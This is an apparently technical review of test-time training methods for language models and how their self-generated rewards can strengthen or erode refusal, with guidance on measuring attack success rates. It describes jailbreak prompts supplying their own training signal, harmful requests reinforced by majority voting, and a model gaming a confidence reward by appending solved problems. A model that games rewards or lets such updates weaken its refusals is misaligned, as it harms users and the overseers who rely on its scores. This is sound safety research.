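A prompt with a perplexity of 15 causes no update because it is below the threshold of $e^3$, which is about 20. A prompt at 40 gets a weight of 0.2, and one at 400 gets a weight of 2. The software then takes one gradient step to lower the weighted perplexity, $S(x)P(x)$, changing only a LoRA adapter. Hu and colleagues skip low-perplexity prompts because high-perplexity ones improved the model more in their tests, and prompts with very low perplexity could make it worse.

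The user writes all the training text here. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) contain strings of random-looking characters, which have very high perplexity and would therefore get a large weight. A harmful request in plain English might cause no update.

TLM raised Llama 3 8B's score on medical questions from 0.127 to 0.237, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.1% to 80.7%. An online version answers prompts as they arrive and updates the adapter every 100 prompts, which is closer to what an operator would run. It scored only 0.134 on medicine but beat the offline version on agriculture.

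An update that trains the model to predict a question also improves its answer if the gradients for the question and the answer point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues computed the inner product of the two gradients for 400 batches of questions and reference answers, and it was zero or positive in 98.75% of them. All the batches came from geography, agriculture, medicine and finance, so they don't show whether the same update makes a refusal more or less probable.

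### Rewarding the most common answer

TTRL trains the model on its own answers. In the original version, by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, the software extracts the final answer from each of 64 samples and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common one and 0 to the rest. It then trains the model on 32 of the 64 with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each reward with the others for the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

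$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

A question from Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping*, shows how this can go wrong. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 17 that leaves a multiple of 18 when added to 11,213,141. The correct answer is 13, but the model's most common answer was 4. Suppose that eight samples give 4, 4, 4, 13, 13, 5, 14 and 1. The vote picks 4, so the first three samples get a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, which gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and the other five −0.77. Leaving aside GRPO's limits on the size of a change, the update is proportional to

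$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \, \nabla_W \log p_W(y_i \mid x).$$

The step reinforces the full text of the three samples whose final answer was 4, including their faulty reasoning. It makes the two correct samples less probable, with the same weight as the samples that wrongly answered 5, 14 and 1. If all eight samples had agreed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would not have changed.

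Even a wrong vote produces some correct rewards. The answers 5, 14 and 1 are wrong, so their reward of 0 is correct, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the vote initially found the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the wrong answers were widely scattered. Sampling more answers makes the result of the vote steadier, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, but it cannot correct a wrong answer that the model favours.

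Zuo and colleagues report large gains in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. They adapted the model to each set separately and tested it on the questions it had just trained on, after up to 80 rounds for AIME. They left continuous streams of new questions to future work, so we can infer little from these results about a deployed assistant.

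### A harmful request in the same code

Voting requires software that can extract a short answer and compare it with others. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks have no suitable rule for this. On such tasks the code will still return something, and the vote will depend on it. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, the extractor took the final token of each answer.

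Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription and the model writes eight answers, five of which refuse. For simplicity, assume the extractor returns the last word of each answer, ignoring punctuation.

| Answers | Last words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refusals ("I can't help with that") | that, that, that | 1 | +1.29 |
| Two other refusals | request, illegal | 0 | −0.77 |
| Three answers that fulfil the request | ink, signature, pharmacist | 0 | −0.77 |

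The word "that" wins the vote. The step makes refusals with this ending more probable, but it makes the other two refusals less probable, with the same weight as the harmful answers. Two refusals ending in "that" would win even if the other six answers fulfilled the request, as long as those six all ended in different words. If the model usually ended its helpful answers with "Let me know if you have questions", the word "questions" could win instead. Khattar and colleagues say TTRL strengthened refusal more than compliance in their tests because refusals have stock endings.

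Another extractor looks for a number and returns an empty string if it finds none. A refusal and a harmful answer without numbers then get the same label and reward, while a harmful answer with numbers gets a different label. Khattar and colleagues tried this extractor too, and in some preliminary runs it strengthened refusal further, but the effect was not consistent across models and attacks. They also tried giving no reward when the winning label is not a number. This filter stops an ordinary harmful request from causing an update. However, a prompt that combines a harmful request with a mathematics question can still produce a numeric label, and the reward then reinforces the whole answer.

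Grouping answers by meaning would keep incidental differences in wording from affecting the update. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a method that does this, rewarding each answer according to the size of its group and skipping questions whose answers are too scattered or too uniform. Differently worded refusals could then count together, as could harmful answers with the same content.

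### Rewarding confidence

Certainty rewards need no extractor, only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The model again trains on its own answers. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at position $t$, the main versions are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ |
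| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |

$H$ is the entropy and $U$ is the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The first two rewards are high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each position, and the last is the probability of the whole answer. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, derive it from voting. The probability that two sampled answers are identical is $\sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$, which is highest when one answer takes all the probability. Their loss for a sampled answer is

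$$-\left(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\right)\log p_W(y \mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model and $\alpha$ is a small constant, such as 0.1.

Sequence probability strongly favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token refusal has a probability of about 0.36, while a helpful 300-token answer has a probability of about two in ten million. The rule might therefore reinforce brief stock refusals, to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, though it would equally favour a brief harmful reply. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tried the logarithm of this probability as a reward, and both the length and the accuracy of the answers fell sharply.

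Zhao and colleagues prefer self-certainty, and their experiments offer a likely reason why Tent fails on language models. Accuracy rose and then collapsed when they used self-certainty directly as a loss, but training was stable when they used it only to rank answers to the same question through GRPO. When a frozen copy of the model scored the answers instead, the model learned after about 100 updates to raise its score by adding an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed.

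Results for the token-entropy reward are mixed. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports gains for six models, but Zhao and colleagues found that the reward made a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeat a single character whatever the prompt. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Prabhudesai and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, while the model that collapsed was a base model prone to repetition.

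Two groups compared the rules on equal terms. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Huang and colleagues trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. Prabhudesai and colleagues used five benchmarks and mostly tested on the questions they had trained on.

| | Huang and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Prabhudesai and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model |
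|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.2 | 50.2 |
| TTRL | 38.1 | 55.9 |
| Token entropy | 35.7 | 57.7 |
| Self-certainty | 34.8 | 55.5 |
| Random rewards | not tested | 52.8 |
| Rewards from correct answers | 38.3 | not tested |

No rule is best in both columns, and even random rewards brought a small gain. Some of the improvement comes from formatting answers correctly. On AIME, the token-entropy reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 11.0% to 27.0%, but a reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 15.6%.

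### Methods that use outside signals

Several related methods are not label-free. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues trained models on the solved examples that accompany each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Cursor's Composer learns from users' reactions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to TTRL to check popular answers before they earn a reward.

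In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a model invents problems and then solves them. The reward for arithmetic and algebra comes from a vote, which is label-free, while the reward for programming is the share of unit tests that the code passes when run. This outside check can catch a mistake that would win a vote, but it doesn't make the method safe, because malicious code can pass its tests too.

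### Settings that affect safety

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_W \,\Vert\, p_{W_0}),$$

where $W_0$ are the original weights and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues varied $\beta$ while training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Raising it from 0 to 0.005 changed accuracy on MATH-500 only from 59.8% to 61.2%, but on a programming benchmark, which was not part of the training, accuracy went from 8.1% to 15.3%. The original model scored 9.3%. An operator who watched only the mathematics score would have seen little reason to use the penalty. Refusal is also outside the reward, so it might benefit in the same way. Khattar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, and their safety results therefore describe TTRL without this restraint.

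The software computes the penalty on the prompts in the stream, so if none of them is harmful, nothing directly keeps the model's replies to harmful requests from changing. Wang and colleagues use the model from the previous step as the penalty's reference, which limits the size of each update but lets the model drift a long way over many updates.

The effect of a given number of steps depends on the learning rate. With Adam, the usual optimiser, one step moves each trained weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Twenty steps at $10^{-5}$, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, can therefore move a weight further than 250 steps at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, as in Khattar and colleagues'. Fewer steps may be enough. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports useful gains within 10 steps and that lowering the entropy further can harm reasoning. He and colleagues found that performance rose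 and then fell with every reward of this kind that they tested. Settings do not transfer reliably between models. Zhao and colleagues' original recipe made larger models collapse at the very start, so they had to cut the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, simplify the prompt and sample more answers.

Training an adapter instead of all the weights preserves more of what the model already knows. Hu and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B to specialist subjects and then tested it on grade-school mathematics. The version trained with an adapter had forgotten less than the version with all its weights trained. However, using an adapter does not guarantee that the model will preserve its refusal behaviour. Khattar and colleagues trained only adapters, and refusal rates still changed.

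The operator must also decide how long updates last and whose prompts contribute to them. Discarding each update after one answer protects later users, but it requires a lot of computation with TTRL, where 64 answers of up to 3,072 tokens each can add up to almost 200,000 tokens before the first step. Online TLM needs 100 prompts per update, which one person might take weeks to write. Keeping the updates and pooling everyone's prompts eases both problems, but then one user's harmful requests can change the answers that all the others get. Giving each user a separate adapter confines the damage to that user. Neither separate adapters nor discarding updates offers much protection against a user who is trying to jailbreak the model, because the attacker's own prompt can supply the training signal for the answer that follows.

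## Predicting what a self-generated reward will reinforce

TTRL rewards the model's most common answer, so which answer an update will strengthen can be predicted from how often the model gives each one. He et al. derived a formula for the size of the change, which depends on how common that answer already is, not on whether it is right. This implies that training on a harmful request should make the model's usual response more frequent, whether that is to refuse or to comply.

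### The sharpening formula

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the winning answer before an update, and $p'$ the probability afterwards. The expected reward is then simply $p'$. Against this stands a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the previous version of the model. The cheapest way to reach a given $p'$ is to scale up every text that ends in the winning answer by one factor and scale down all other texts by another. The quantity to maximise is therefore

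$$p' - \beta\left[p'\log\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right].$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting probability of $p = 0.6$, the first update raises the odds from 1.5 to about 4.1, a probability of 0.80. A second update raises the probability to 0.92 and a third to 0.97, an effect He et al. call sharpening.

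The odds keep multiplying because the penalty's reference point moves with the model. A penalty measured from the original weights would stop the example at 0.80, but this limit is weak when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.005$, a value that He and colleagues tried, the formula lets the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, and in their experiments this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Most of their runs had no penalty, so only the small size of each gradient step limited how much the model changed.

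### Does the winning answer always take over?

He et al. also state a theorem that if the same answer keeps winning and its probability rises strictly at every update, the probability converges to 1, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ with each update.

A probability that rises at every step need not converge to 1. For example, the sequence 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on never passes 0.8. The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to $p'$, which ensures that the probability converges to 1. A learning rate that decays quickly enough would violate this assumption.

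The stated rate holds only for full updates. If each update covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the gap near the end shrinks by a factor of

$$1 - \eta\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right).$$

For $\beta = 1$ this is 0.37 when $\eta = 1$ but 0.94 when $\eta = 0.1$. Narrowing the gap from 10% to 1% takes three full updates, or about 36 that each go a tenth of the way. Smaller steps slow the change but lead to the same end point, so an operator who relies on them also has to limit their number.

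Real training runs behave roughly like this. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers at each step so that chance hardly affected the vote. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had 18% to 40% after ten steps and more than 98% after fifty. The same answer led throughout. Majority voting can therefore reinforce an answer that only a small minority of samples gave at first.

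The argument carries over to the sequence-probability reward, which is by definition higher for more probable text. It does not carry over directly to self-certainty, because an answer can start with an unlikely word and then continue with words the model predicts with high confidence. He et al. expect self-certainty to sharpen the model too, but they give no proof.

### More votes do not correct a wrong majority

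A vote can go wrong in two ways. The model may favour the wrong answer, or it may favour the right one and lose the vote by bad luck in sampling. Wang and colleagues separate the two errors in a simplified setting with only two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct, $m$ the number of samples, and $V$ the probability that the vote disagrees with the answer the model favours. The probability of a wrong label is then

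$$U = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \rho > \tfrac12 \\ 1 - V & \text{if } \rho < \tfrac12, \end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

$V$ shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. This helps when the model favours the right answer and hurts when it favours the wrong one.

Suppose a request is harmful, so the correct response is a refusal, and software can sort every reply into "refuses" or "fulfils". The table gives the probability that the vote rewards fulfilling the request. The numbers of samples are odd to avoid ties.

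| Samples | Model fulfils the request 40% of the time | Model fulfils the request 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 65 | 5% | 95% |
| 257 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

With nine samples, the model that usually fulfils the request still gets the right label about a quarter of the time, by luck. With 257 it practically never does. (The bound is loose. At 65 samples it allows an error of 27% in the first column, while the true figure is 5%.)

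Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Nearly all the majority-vote labels were wrong. During training, agreement among the model's samples rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero. An operator without the correct answers could see only the rising agreement, which looked like progress.

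As Wang and colleagues point out, a firm but wrong majority looks exactly like a firm and correct one, so no statistic computed from the votes can reveal this kind of error. Detecting it generally takes information from outside the model.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues' main experiment ran for much longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight samples each, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. A parallel run used the correct answers as labels. For a while, training on the majority vote worked as well as training on the correct answers, or slightly better. Later, the reward from the vote kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the accuracy on the test problems fell.

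They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting ended in collapse. Even when they combined the most stable choices, collapse came at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Taking many small updates from one round of answers was the worst choice, because the later updates used out-of-date votes. The most extreme version of this caused collapse within 20 steps.

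The model also collapsed sooner when it sampled more answers per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole first pass with eight or fewer. Wang and colleagues instead got steadier training from 64 samples than from 16, but they trained on only 83 problems, with a model that already solved almost half of them. The steadier vote from more samples probably speeds up sharpening in both cases, which helps while most labels are right but makes a long run collapse sooner.

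The starting model matters as much as the settings. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters and only pre-training collapsed by step 40, while a version further trained on example answers lasted longer. He et al. suggest running a model to collapse on purpose to test how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers. They describe the test as label-free, but they define collapse as the point when fewer than 1% of a model's rewards match the true ones, and checking that requires correct answers. An operator could still run the test before deployment on questions with known answers.

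One experiment tested whether training corrects mistakes or only entrenches the model's preferences. The model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded for answers to which it gave a high average log-probability per token. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

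Sharpening alone cannot explain TTRL's gains, though. If training on a question changed only the answer to that question, the trained model could at best match the original model's majority vote. But a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on a set of competition problems after TTRL, while the original model's majority vote over 1,024 samples scored 50.8%. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the answers to others. More direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained a model on six problems whose top-rewarded samples were mostly wrong and found that its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. The test was small, and it was favourable because the model could already correct each unseen problem by training on that problem alone.

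Collapse also looks different under different rewards. In a comparison of five rewards on the same model, performance declined gradually under majority voting and self-certainty. Sequence probability made the answers shorter and shorter. The two rewards that average over tokens, token entropy and average log-probability, led the model to repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to predict and raises the average. An operator can spot very short or repetitive answers without labels, but the gradual decline under majority voting is harder to notice.

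### Why small sets of questions seem safer

The small size of the benchmarks may explain why TTRL got good results on them even though collapse is so common. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always did on 512. Repetition is evidently not the cause, since the model stayed stable after training on each of the 32 problems 600 times, but collapsed on the largest subset after little more than one pass.

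Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally, by making it memorise answers to a few problems, whereas a large set forces a change in its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original. After 600 steps, the divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two is weak evidence for a difference between stability and collapse. They also measured the divergence only on the training problems, so it doesn't show how replies to other prompts had changed.

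Two further tests support the result itself. In the first, training on the 40 problems of the AMC competition improved accuracy on both AMC and AIME 2024, without collapse. The second used 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won the vote with more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps every label was wrong, yet accuracy on both competitions still rose.

He and colleagues conclude that test-time training is a safe use of these rewards. By "safe" they mean that reasoning does not collapse; they did not test refusal. Even by that definition, results from Wang and colleagues give reason for caution. They adapted five models to three competition sets of 30, 30 and 83 problems, all well below the size at which He and colleagues saw trouble. TTRL, which uses majority voting, collapsed in two of its 15 runs, both on AIME 2025 with models that could solve fewer than 1% of the problems. The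 token-entropy reward collapsed in seven of 15, including a run on the 83-problem set with a model that started at 34.3% accuracy. Using a small problem set therefore protects fairly well against collapse with majority voting, but poorly with token entropy.

A deployed assistant that keeps one adapter for all its users resembles the large subsets, because new prompts keep arriving. An adapter that is reset to its original weights after one task is much closer to the small subsets.

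### Three repairs from 2026

Several groups have tried to make the self-generated signal more reliable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled each problem 64 times and compared how often an answer appeared with how often it was right. Common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between were unpredictable. Their method, DDRL, leaves out the middle group. It keeps 32 of the 64 samples. At most half of those match the most common answer, and the rest come from the rarest answers.

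In the earlier example, eight samples gave 4, 4, 4, 13, 13, 5, 14 and 1, and the correct answer was 13. Keeping half of them in this way would leave two 4s and two of the answers that appeared once. The update would no longer penalise 13, but it would still reward 4.

DDRL also replaces GRPO's advantages with a fixed +1 or −1. Under GRPO, if a share $f$ of the samples matches the label, each of them gets an advantage of

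$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

If 60 of 64 samples agree, each gets 0.26. If only five agree, each gets 3.4, so five doubtful samples have about as much total influence as 60 near-unanimous ones. Removing this scaling raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.6%.

In a last stage, DDRL samples 128 new answers per question and trains the model directly on some of those that match the new majority. For the same small model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 45.9% with TTRL, 46.1% with the new selection of samples, 47.0% with fixed advantages added, and 52.9% after the last stage. Most of the gain on this model came from further training on its own consensus, which sharpens it further. On a Llama model, most of the gain came from the selection of samples. DDRL weakens the effect of unreliable votes, whether they are due to chance or to a weak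 wrong majority, but it does not protect against a strong wrong majority, which the last stage would reinforce.

Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, deals only with sampling noise. It pairs a sample that matches the label with one that doesn't, and trains the model to prefer the match. When the vote is divided, it puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order. Those pairs have smaller gradients, so the update is more conservative. The effect can be modest. If the model gives two pairs preference probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, a fall in agreement from 90% to 30% lowers the limit on the size of the update by about 18%.

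PC-Dr.DPO also stores a model's unanimous answers and trains on them again if a later vote disagrees. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it would also preserve a unanimous mistake. Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 model-benchmark combinations. In two of those 24, every method collapsed, and in another, the adapted model scored 28.8%, below the frozen model's 29.6%.

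*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activations instead of its final answers. It averages the activations over each of eight sampled answers and measures how the eight averages differ. A group of eight counts for more if its answers vary noticeably along a moderate number of directions. Within a group, an answer counts for more if it varies in the same directions as the other seven, with weights limited to between 0.25 and 2. On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.6% with SpeCal, compared with 42.7% with TTRL and 46.7% when trained with correct answers. Each step took only 3% longer with SpeCal.

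SpeCal leaves the vote unchanged, and because all its weights are positive, it can never turn a reward into a penalty. It may give less weight to a bad label, whether the label came from sampling noise or a wrong majority, but it doesn't correct the label. Tang and colleagues state that the geometry of the activations is not the same as correctness. It is not the same as harmlessness either, and there is no obvious reason why eight coherent harmful answers should get less weight than eight coherent refusals.

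### The prediction for refusal

Suppose again that software sorts every reply to a harmful request into "refuses" or "fulfils", and each category counts as one answer. With $\beta = 1$, a model that fulfils the request 40% of the time should do so 20% of the time after one full update and 8% after two. A model that starts at 60% should go to 80% and then 92%. Near 50%, the winner of the vote depends largely on chance. If the model fulfils the request 51% of the time, refusal still wins a vote of 65 samples about 44% of the time, and whichever category wins the first few votes is more likely to win later ones.

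A model's overall rate of fulfilling harmful requests is therefore not enough to predict the effect of adaptation. Two models could each fulfil the request in 20% of their replies on a test, one by always fulfilling the same fifth of the requests and always refusing the rest, the other by fulfilling every request one time in five. Training on the test requests should leave the first model at 20% and bring the second close to zero. To tell the two apart, an operator has to sample many replies to each request before adaptation starts.

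The prediction covers only requests the model trains on. In the mathematics experiments, training on some questions also changed the answers to others, and the formula does not predict the size or direction of that change.

It also depends heavily on the assumption that all refusals count as one answer and all compliant replies as another. Software that compares the last words of replies will not group them this way. Suppose a model fulfils a request 60% of the time, in replies with many different endings, and refuses it 40% of the time, with half of the refusals ending in the same word. That ending wins the vote with only 20% of the replies. With $\beta = 1$, one full update raises its share to 40% and makes every other reply about a quarter less likely. Total refusals rise from 40% to 55%, even though the model initially fulfilled the request more often than it refused. In their tests with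 harmful prompts, Khattar and colleagues saw both refusal and compliance grow stronger.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmless request that the model refuses 40% of the time, so a vote that favours stock refusals would make over-refusal worse.

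## Measuring refusal before and after adaptation

Operators can't tell from theory whether adaptation will strengthen or weaken a model's refusals, so they have to measure the effect. The usual test counts how many harmful requests the model fulfils before and after adaptation. This count is easy to misread, because a model that has started to write gibberish can score as very dangerous or perfectly safe, depending on how the scoring software classifies that output.

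### Setting up the comparison

Before adaptation starts, the operator fixes three sets of test prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks with known answers. The adaptation text should exclude these prompts, because changes in the model's responses to requests it has trained on are a poor guide to its responses to new ones. The exception is episodic methods that train on each incoming prompt, including the test prompts, as in the tests by Antonelli and colleagues.

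The original model is a sufficient frozen control when each test prompt stands alone, but a conversation needs a parallel session with the frozen model, like the one Feng and colleagues ran. Their two transcripts diverged despite identical queries and settings, because each contained the model's own replies. Comparing the sessions therefore measures the combined effect of the new weights and the replies they produced. To separate the two, Feng and colleagues also gave the adapted model the frozen session's transcript, and the original model the adapted session's. For attacks that train the model on five harmful examples, Antonelli and colleagues used a different control: they showed the original model the same examples as earlier turns of the conversation, without training on them.

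A third version of the model, adapted on harmless text, shows whether any update would have had the same effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses this design to study ordinary fine-tuning. It compares a reference model trained on correct medical advice with models trained on the same questions, but with some or all of the answers replaced by subtly harmful ones.

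All versions must run under the same conditions. Kaplan found that scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points from one server to another. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) can matter far more. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that removing the original system prompt from a Llama 2 model reduced the share of harmless requests it fully refused from 38% to 14%.

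Tests can completely miss a change in safety behaviour when a model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether it would decline resources and access it did not need. It scored about the same as the model trained on correct advice with reasoning on, but 30 points lower with reasoning off, so operators should test both settings. Feng and colleagues switched reasoning off in the two models that offered it, so their results may not hold for those models with reasoning on.

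The operator then scores the model at several points during adaptation. At each point, the software copies the adapter and keeps the copy fixed while the model answers the test prompts, so that the test doesn't train the model. Testing only at the start and end can miss a dangerous period in between. In one of Khattar and colleagues' runs, a Llama model grew more compliant until about step 100 and then returned to its starting level.

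### One answer or ten

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, averaged over its answers if it gives several to each request. ASR@10 gives the model ten tries at each request and counts the request if any of them fulfils it. If every answer has a 2% chance of complying, the ASR is 2%, but

$$\text{ASR@10} = 1 - (1-0.02)^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

ASR describes a user who asks once, and ASR@10 a user who keeps pressing "regenerate".

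The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model always fulfils one request in 50 and never fulfils the others. Its ASR is still 2%, but its ASR@10 is also 2%. Most models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of chances with a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the average chance, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and how unequal the requests are. The success rate after $N$ tries is then

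$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - \prod_{j=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta + j}{\alpha + \beta + j}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 4.9$, the average chance of success on a single try is again 2%, and ASR@10 is about 11%. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher rate after fifteen.

Adaptation can cause the same kind of reversal. Suppose a frozen model always fulfils the same two of 50 requests and refuses the rest, so its ASR and ASR@10 are both 4%. If adaptation leaves it with a 2% chance of fulfilling each request, its ASR falls to 2% while its ASR@10 rises to 18%. An operator who looked only at the ASR would think the model had become safer.

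Both figures can be computed from the same ten answers, but papers use similar labels for different measures. Antonelli and colleagues' ASR is an average over ten sampled answers. Feng, Qu and colleagues' ASR@1 comes from a single answer in which the model always picks its most probable next token. They report the average over ten sampled answers separately, and for their frozen Llama model it was 14.3%, while ASR@10 was 20%. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, ASR@10 would have been 79%, so a few requests must have accounted for most of the successes.

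### What 50 requests can show

Antonelli and colleagues' main test has 50 harmful requests, so a single request moves ASR@10 by 2 points. If the model fulfils one of the 50, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson and Bayesian intervals for small test sets. The more familiar standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is zero when the model fulfils no requests, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certainly zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 50 extends to 7.1%.

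Ten answers to each of 50 requests give less information than one answer to each of 500, because answers to the same request tend to agree. Averaging the answers to each request still removes some of the sampling randomness. In a worked example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

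A paired comparison looks at each request under both versions of the model, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Let $b$ be the number of requests that only the adapted model fulfils and $c$ the number that only the frozen model fulfils. Out of $n$ requests, the change and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the frozen model fulfils 5 of 50 requests and the adapted model fulfils 10. Only the adapted model fulfils 6 of the requests ($b = 6$), and only the frozen model fulfils 1 ($c = 1$). The fulfilment rate rises by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.1 points. If the operator had used different requests for each version, the standard error would have been 7.1 points.

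Even this rise could be due to chance. If adaptation had no effect, each of the seven changed requests would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. The smallest change that would pass the usual 5% threshold is six requests all changing in the same direction, which is 12 percentage points with 50 requests.

Kaplan calculated the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the models compared. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many requests, so detecting a change of 5 points would take roughly 170 to 760 requests. Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the same model answers everything twice and the operator measures the difference between the two sets of answers, which is all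 noise.

### Reporting the worst step

Antonelli and colleagues adapted seven models on the harmful request itself, using LoRA adapters, and tested them after 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps. Their headline result is that average ASR@10 rose from 4% to 17%. That figure takes the worst step for each model separately. With the same number of steps for every model, the averages are lower:

| Steps | Average ASR@10 |
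|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 5.7% |
| Worst step for each model | 17.1% |

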